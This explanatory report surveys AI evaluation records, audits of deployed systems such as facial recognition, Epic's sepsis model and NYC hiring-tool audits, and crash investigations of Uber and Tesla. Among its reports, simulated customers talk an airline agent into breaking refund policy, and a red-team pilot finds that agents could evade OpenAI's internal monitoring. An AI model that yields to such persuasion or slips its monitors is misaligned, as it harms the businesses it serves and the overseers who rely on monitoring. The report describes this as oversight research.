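A useful comparison is a tool that flags everything. It never misses, but every acceptable configuration becomes a false alarm. If a share *p* of the configurations really have too many permissions, its score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The formula also works backwards, so the scores that Zhao reports for this tool reveal *p* for each source:

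| Source | Share with too many permissions | F1, flag everything | F1, five rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 24% | 0.388 | 0.448 | +0.060 |
| n8n | 8% | 0.154 | 0.411 | +0.257 |
| MCP | 49% | 0.654 | 0.644 | −0.010 |
| InjecAgent | 60% | 0.750 | 0.961 | +0.211 |
| SWE-agent | 40% | 0.574 | 0.570 | −0.004 |
| Synthetic | 62% | 0.763 | 0.842 | +0.079 |
| **All together** | **43%** | **0.601** | **0.654** | **+0.053** |

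The rules help on four sources and are useless on two. A company whose agents resemble those in the MCP source would do just as well by flagging them all. A buyer who read only the last row would miss this and conclude that the rules are slightly better than flagging everything.

Separate scores would also mislead her without a comparison to flagging everything. The rules score lowest on n8n, at 0.411, but they beat that baseline by the most there because few n8n configurations have a problem. Their score on MCP is much higher, at 0.644, but no better than the baseline.

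The best score is 0.961, on InjecAgent, but a rule that looks only at the order in which a configuration lists its items scores 1.000 there. A high score on InjecAgent therefore reflects how the data was assembled. For CrewAI, n8n and MCP, a language model decided which configurations had too many permissions, so F1 on those sources measures agreement with that model, which may be wrong.

Zhao reran the test with every software version fixed and got identical output. Anyone who repeats it will get 0.654 again. To interpret this score, they also need the results for each source, the simple comparison and the origin of the labels.

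### From better scores to more reliable systems

These studies are strong evidence that evaluation records help people find faults. People with access to tasks and transcripts repeatedly found errors, some of them large, that were not visible from the scores.

They give some support to the second. Buchanan and colleagues released their repairs as Terminal-Bench 2.1, and OpenAI abandoned a test it had helped make. But these are corrections to the measurement, so an agent that scores 12 points higher after a test is repaired is only as reliable as it was before.

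There is much less evidence that AI systems become more reliable as a result. The most direct evidence comes from work that Kirgis and colleagues summarise. People read transcripts, noticed that agents lacked a tool they needed, and supplied it. Adding the tool often improved performance by more than 10%, though these gains were on benchmarks, not in actual use.

Better measurement can also help a buyer choose a more reliable system. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the airline tasks without known faults. But in the transcripts, simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example by granting a refund it should have refused. An airline that knew this could avoid the worse agent, but none of these studies checked whether a buyer did so or whether its customers got better service.

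The airline tasks also do not show that half of all test questions are faulty. Researchers tend to re-examine benchmarks that look suspicious, and a review that finds no faults makes a less interesting paper.

### What draft guidance and open formats ask for

NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments to suit an organisation's needs. The organisation states its objectives, decides what to measure and how, takes the measurements, and interprets them.

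The NIST draft sets no standard list of tests. The consultant Larry Marks (2026) welcomes this in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, because companies can become good at proving they completed an assessment without learning much about the risk. He notes that the draft warns against treating a score as a target and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation. But two companies can both follow the method and keep quite different records, which is a drawback for an auditor. Zhao sent NIST a comment proposing that evaluation records name exactly what the evaluator tested.

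AI 800-2, a narrower draft from January 2026, deals only with automated benchmarks. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Both documents are voluntary.

Open formats are more specific. Every Eval Ever, a shared format with a public collection of results, has fields for the prompt template, the sampling settings and the evaluator's relationship to the developer. It can hold both overall scores and results for single tasks. Converters import results from common testing software, so evaluators don't have to re-enter them by hand.

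In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used this collection to measure what evaluators report. They examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, grouped by model, benchmark and measure. Of these groups, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Most lacked both the temperature and the limit on answer length. For tests of agents, every group lacked the plan and the limits under which the agent worked.

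Some evaluators may have kept these settings without publishing them, or published them where the converters didn't look. Still, an outsider who starts from the public record usually can't repeat the test. Developers and independent evaluators had both reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For those pairs, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while independent evaluators supplied 16.6%.

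For 98.2% of all such pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can seldom compare two sources. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for random variation, but nobody can tell which without the evaluation settings.

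### Secret tests and controlled access

Many developers and benchmark makers have a reason not to publish their full evaluation records. Once tasks and answers are online, developers may train on them, even by accident, and agents can look them up during the test. Both problems have occurred with SWE-bench Verified. Transcripts can also contain trade secrets or personal data, and someone who reads the transcript of a successful attack in a hacking test may learn how to carry it out.

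One response is to keep the tasks secret. CAISI uses a version of one hacking benchmark that includes private tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on unseen data. OpenAI recommends protecting published tasks with passwords and adding unique strings of text so that developers can filter the tasks out of training data.

Secret tests can also be faulty, and outsiders can't check them. Outsiders could find the errors in the airline tasks because the company that wrote the tasks had published them. If the company had kept them private, the benchmark might still be understating every model's score, and only the company could have found out why.

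Kirgis and colleagues propose controlled access instead. Only independent evaluators would see the transcripts, after someone had removed names and other sensitive details. This answers most of the objection, since an auditor does not need the answers to be public. It would also work for dangerous material if the auditors had suitable clearance and secure computers. But a few people, rather than anyone, could then check the results, so the party under examination should not choose those people.

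An evaluator can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret tasks before the test, so that an auditor who gains access later can confirm that the tasks are the same. Once the evaluator retires a test, it has little reason to protect the answers and can publish any harmless tasks and transcripts.

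## Audits of deployed systems

People audit a deployed system hoping to change it or the way its owner uses it, whereas repairing a benchmark corrects a measurement. Two past audits led to such changes. One was done without help from the companies involved, and the other used a hospital's own records.

### Two audits that led to changes

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well software from three companies could tell men from women in photographs. They sent each system the same 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three systems made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The researchers needed only black-box access, which the companies sold to anyone.

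Raji and Buolamwini then asked whether naming the companies had made a difference. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they ran the same pictures through newer versions of the three companies' software and through software from two companies the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
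| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out even worse and improved since, as they should have if the whole industry was getting better. The named companies also knew which pictures the auditors would use and could have tuned their software to them.

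*Saving Face* (2020) answers part of this objection because it used a different set of pictures. Amazon, which had also been publicly audited by then, had a gap in error of 0.50 percentage points between its best and worst groups. Microsoft's gap was 0.25 points. Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had named, had a gap of 19.10 points. Being named therefore probably did lead companies to fix the fault. However, large gaps remained on other tasks, and *Saving Face* suggests that companies may repair only what auditors publicly test.

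Vendors have since withdrawn or restricted some of these products. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over policing, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its system. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that predicted people's gender.

The second audit examined a tool that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, had sold the tool to hundreds of US hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the tool's stored scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

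Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. In Michigan the figure was 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays, 843 of which involved sepsis. Doctors would have had to look at about eight patients to find one case, and the model missed 1,709 cases, or 67%.

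The study covered a single health system. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the alert level themselves. Tuning can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it can't raise the 0.63, which doesn't depend on the alert level. In 2022 Epic changed the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

A later Michigan study of the original model, by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), suggests that even the 0.63 overstated its performance. When the researchers used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, they got 0.62. When they also excluded scores from after doctors began to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as chance. It seems to have relied partly on signs of the doctors' suspicion, such as the tests they ordered.

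The Michigan researchers relied on each patient's score, the time of the score, and the eventual diagnosis, so an outsider with only black-box access could not have done this work. None of these studies measured whether the changes that followed saved patients or prevented wrongful identifications. They are therefore evidence that audits can make a system more accurate, but weaker evidence that audits prevent harm.

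### New York City's hiring audits

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) made New York the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. Employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen candidates or choose staff for promotion must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that they use the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day.

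For each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest share. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. This just satisfies the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

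The New York law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure, and may keep using the tool, although it could be sued under other laws. The audit also does not cover age or disability, so it would not help an applicant who suspects that a CV-ranking tool marks down older people.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the published audits and notices of 391 employers in late 2023. Each student acted as a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%), and only 11 had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers of, for example, warehouse workers.

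### Why silence is hard to interpret

The study can't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces a person's judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

An employer that gives a CV-ranking tool 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit. Another employer using the same tool doesn't need one if it gives the interview 40% and the ranking 30%, even if the ranking discriminates in exactly the same way. Outsiders can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit.

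Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why an employer might have published nothing that they could find. Whether the employer has broken the law depends on the reason:

| Possible reason | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
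| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is in scope |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if its tool is in scope |
| It published the audit somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an investigator can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used a tool that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 14 did.

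The employers' replies did not settle the question. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which may have protected applicants or may only have replaced a biased tool with a biased recruiter.

The published audits are probably not typical either. All but nine of their 386 impact ratios were at least 0.8. But auditors among the 16 experts and practitioners interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be rational for the employer, because fines under the city's law are at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while posting a bad result on its website could help applicants win a far more expensive discrimination case.

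### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all of that software.

Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example with the ratio of 0.8 did not state their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants like these, they found that many of the tools could be violating the four-fifths rule.

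Pooling can hide discrimination as well. The city allows a vendor to give the auditor combined data from several employers. Suppose one employer's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another employer's tool advances 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.6. Together they advance 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's worked example appears to merge data across positions and even employers.

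The required measure may also have little to do with how an employer uses the tool. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer with 300 applicants may interview only the top 30, and two groups with equal shares above the median can have very unequal shares in the top tenth.

Employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The law does not require a public archive, so the researchers had to make their own copies to compare one year with the next. They dropped one report from their data because it disappeared before they saved it properly.

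### Enforcement

The department mostly waited for complaints. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They said the department found fewer because it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both groups had the same documents, so better records would not have eliminated the difference.

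A complaint-driven system would probably not have worked even if every call had arrived. A rejected applicant has no way of knowing whether a tool ranked her, how much weight the employer gave it, or whether the law applies. The employer has the duty to tell her, but it may be breaking the law itself.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. These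 changes make enforcement more likely, but there is no evidence yet that they have made hiring fairer.

In 2023 the Comptroller criticised how the city's own agencies governed AI. His follow-up found progress, but City & State (2026) reports that the city still lacks a complete inventory of its AI tools, and auditors can't examine unlisted tools.

### Public documentation

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the fullest record of what companies publish about their large general-purpose models. It covers 100 items, such as whether a company discloses where its training data came from or how much computing power it used. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

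The fall overstates how much companies changed, because the new edition added harder items and several companies that had never taken part. Even so, companies were most secretive about what auditors most often ask for: training data, computing power, and what happens once people use the models.

Smaller developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training and limits. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, using data from 2022. About 74% of the cards described how the developer trained the model, but only about 17% had a completed section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation.

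Even a perfect score on such an index would not make a model auditable. A company earns a point for publishing a statement, whether or not the statement is true. If a model card gives an accuracy of 91%, a buyer learns only what the developer claims. To test the claim, an auditor needs the records of the evaluation, or enough access to run a new one. Epic, for example, had disclosed an accuracy figure for its sepsis model, and hospitals could read it for years before anyone checked it against patients' records.

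Disclosure still helps an audit. Wong and colleagues could show that Epic's tool fell short partly because Epic had given a number.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. From August to October 2026, it had much deeper access to Anthropic than New York's auditors usually get to the companies they audit. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems build better AI systems, progress could become too fast for anyone to check whether the new models are safe.

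Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It was open about how uncertain this was:

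| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark scale | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scale under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

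METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence. Anthropic's reason for removing it was that it could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but a company could also use it to hide something embarrassing.

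The agreement limited that risk. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to say that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed. That trust matters more because METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different verdict.

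The work found a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number, but its readers were unlikely to guess how close the figure was to 2.

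This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, so the filing does not establish that METR persuaded it.

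METR has also disagreed with the company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One problem was an internal survey of how much staff gained from AI, which METR considered too small and too loosely worded to show much. This disagreement is some evidence of independence, but the access is still voluntary, and METR knows that Anthropic could refuse it next year.

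### Levels of assurance

An outside "audit" of an AI company can mean anything from one afternoon of queries to METR's eleven weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely largely on what the company gives them. Higher levels cover more of the organisation and rely less on the company's claims. At the highest level, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

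The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Nobody yet knows how to deliver the top level. Auditors would need to confirm, for example, that the model they tested is the one customers use and that the company has no undisclosed training runs. The cryptographic and hardware methods for confirming such things have so far worked only on small models or in prototypes.

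An audit's level describes how thoroughly the auditor examined the system, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether the system is safe. A second-level audit might find serious faults, while a first-level audit might find none because it was shallow. The levels would be most useful in contracts and in laws such as Illinois's, because a law that specifies a level is harder to satisfy with a superficial audit.

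METR's description of its earlier work fits the lower levels. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined Anthropic's case that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage, using both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR considered the review a step towards rigorous outside scrutiny, but acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game them.

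### What auditors and developers report

Developers seem to favour audits in principle. Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% of the 51 who replied agreed that companies building the most advanced AI should have third parties audit their models. The survey was sent to 92 people, and those who replied may have been the keenest on audits. They could also agree without committing to an audit.

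Auditors are less satisfied. *Who Audits the Auditors?* drew on 152 survey responses and ten interviews, and only 1% of respondents considered the existing regulation of audits sufficient. Auditors have an interest in more regulation because it brings them work, but their complaints match what happened in New York.

Limited access is one obstacle. Most employers rent their hiring tools, so neither the employer nor the auditor it hires can usually see the vendor's training data or the software that produces the scores. The city has power over the employer but often not over the vendor. Lack of access matters in court too. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists employment cases by how much evidence the people affected could obtain. When the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup for automatically rejecting older applicants, it had full access, and the company settled for $365,000.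 Drivers who challenged Uber and Lyft over automated deactivations got no access and lost, but they also faced arbitration clauses, so they may have lost for reasons other than a lack of evidence.

Standards are also weak. Cen and Alur point out that New York's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reached similar conclusions after their firm built software to automate these audits and ran into problems with the required data, the choice of groups and the impact ratio. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes borrowing from financial auditing.

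Better tools alone won't solve the problems with auditing deployed systems. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 people who audit AI and catalogued 435 audit tools. Most of the tools help set standards or measure performance, while few help people discover harms or act on audit results.

In New York the employer hires and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from pollution audits. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid its own environmental auditor. For a randomly selected half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit. The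 plants they audited also cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the payment. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also quite different from measuring bias in a hiring tool, because experts disagree about how to measure bias. But nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI audits, and the result is hard to reconcile with the view that professional ethics are enough to keep auditors honest.

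Finally, an audit often has no consequences. *AI auditing* (2024) compared audits by regulators, journalists, academics, consultants and others, and found that only some led to accountability. Facial-recognition companies could have ignored *Gender Shades* if their customers and the press had not read it. A New York employer with an unfavorable audit has good reason to keep it private.

### Audit-washing

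Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses a weak audit to look trustworthy. In a well-known case, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, announced in January 2021 that an outside audit had found no bias problem in its assessments. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that the audit had covered only one use, pre-built tests for people early in their careers. It had not examined the analysis of candidates' faces, which critics had attacked most. When HireVue announced the audit's result, it also said it had stopped using that analysis.

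New York's law can cause the same confusion on a larger scale. Gerchick and colleagues quote news reports saying that the law makes companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", but it only requires them to publish some ratios. A candidate who finds an audit on an employer's website may take it as proof that the software is unbiased.

I think the charge is true of many audits but is not a good argument against auditing. HireVue's critics could see what was wrong because they knew what the auditor had and had not examined. Without an audit, they would have had even less information. The danger is greatest when a company publishes only the verdict. A useful test is whether a sceptical reader can find out the audit's scope, what the auditor had access to, who paid, and what the company removed.

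An audit of Pymetrics, another hiring company, comes closer to passing that test. Its software had candidates play simple games and compared their results with those of an employer's successful staff. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) examined the company's source code, documents and data and found that it checked each model against the four-fifths rule before use, as it claimed. Pymetrics funded the work, but the researchers published their methods and the questions they set out to answer. They did not test whether success at the games predicts success at the job, so the audit supports only the company's claim about fairness between groups.

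In a pilot, OpenAI let two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend three weeks trying to evade the software that monitors the AI agents its staff use. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that an agent could avoid monitoring in several ways. It also reports that, when the researchers started, the software did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

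## Incidents in which records were decisive or missing

Accident investigators must rely on whatever records the system and its owners happened to keep, whereas auditors can ask for records in advance. Each of the five accounts below covers which records existed, who held them, what they showed, what remained unknown, and who was held responsible for the outcome.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car had recorded what its sensors detected, how its software classified each object and what the software planned to do. Uber gave this data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision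 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses it to reconstruct the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
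| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
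| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never predicted that she would cross its path. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it switched between "vehicle", "unknown" and "bicycle", it treated her as a new object that had not yet moved.

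Uber had also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second after detecting an emergency, without alerting the operator. It would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible.

A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact could have saved Herzberg. At that moment, the car was still about 47 metres away and the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Within the software's own braking limits, the car could have stopped from 44.6 mph in about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

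The record of the software's plans shows that the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction when it lost more than five miles per hour in the last 2.5 seconds. The speeds alone would have misled investigators into thinking it was braking for a pedestrian.

Uber was under investigation and had supplied the main evidence, so the NTSB compared that evidence with data from Volvo's control modules. The two sets of data matched on how the car had moved. Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the investigators had to rely on Uber for that information.

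Other records contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her report unusual events. The tablet's data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes, and once for about five of the last six seconds.

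The outside video was less reliable as a record of how visible Herzberg was. She appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. When police drove the same car towards an officer with a bicycle under the same lighting, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking while its own system was driving, so there was no record of what Volvo's would have done. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, and the braking system avoided hitting her in 17, but the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

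The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The agency does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

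In a Florida case, the victims' lawyers had to recover the data themselves, whereas the company in the Tempe case had handed its data over. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

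After a crash, a Tesla compiles a "snapshot" of what its cameras and software detected and sends it to the company. Engineers can turn the snapshot into a video of what the car detected and planned. The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) recounts that Tesla searched its servers using two identification numbers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

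The car's computer held a second copy. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, describe what happened to both copies:

- Moments after the crash, the car uploaded the snapshot, and Tesla's servers confirmed that they had received it. The car then automatically marked its own copy for deletion.
- About two months later, a police investigator took the computer to a Tesla service centre. The technician said the data was corrupted. He later testified that he had never switched on the unit that held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it.
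- In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept it.
- That October a hacker known as greentheonly searched a forensic copy of the unit's contents. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

This worked because deleting a file usually only marks its space as free, and the contents survive until something overwrites them. Tesla had proposed switching the unit on to see what it held, but the hacker objected that this could start a software update and destroy the evidence.

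The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, but she refused. She found that Tesla had possessed the snapshot from the start and had been negligent in failing to find it, but she saw too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or destroyed anything. She ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and testing the data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database, but nobody has established who did so or why.

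The recovered snapshot established that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. But the software planned a path straight through the parked vehicle. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped the company because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car failing to warn McGee that the road was ending. Their dispute was over whose duty it was to prevent the crash, since they agreed on what the data showed.

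The jury found Tesla 33% liable in August 2025. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

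The dispute over the data may have hurt Tesla's case more than the data did. Thadani and Siddiqui quote an anonymous person familiar with the case who thinks the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant in its request for a new trial. Juries do not explain their reasons, so nobody can say how much of the $200 million was a penalty for poor record-keeping.

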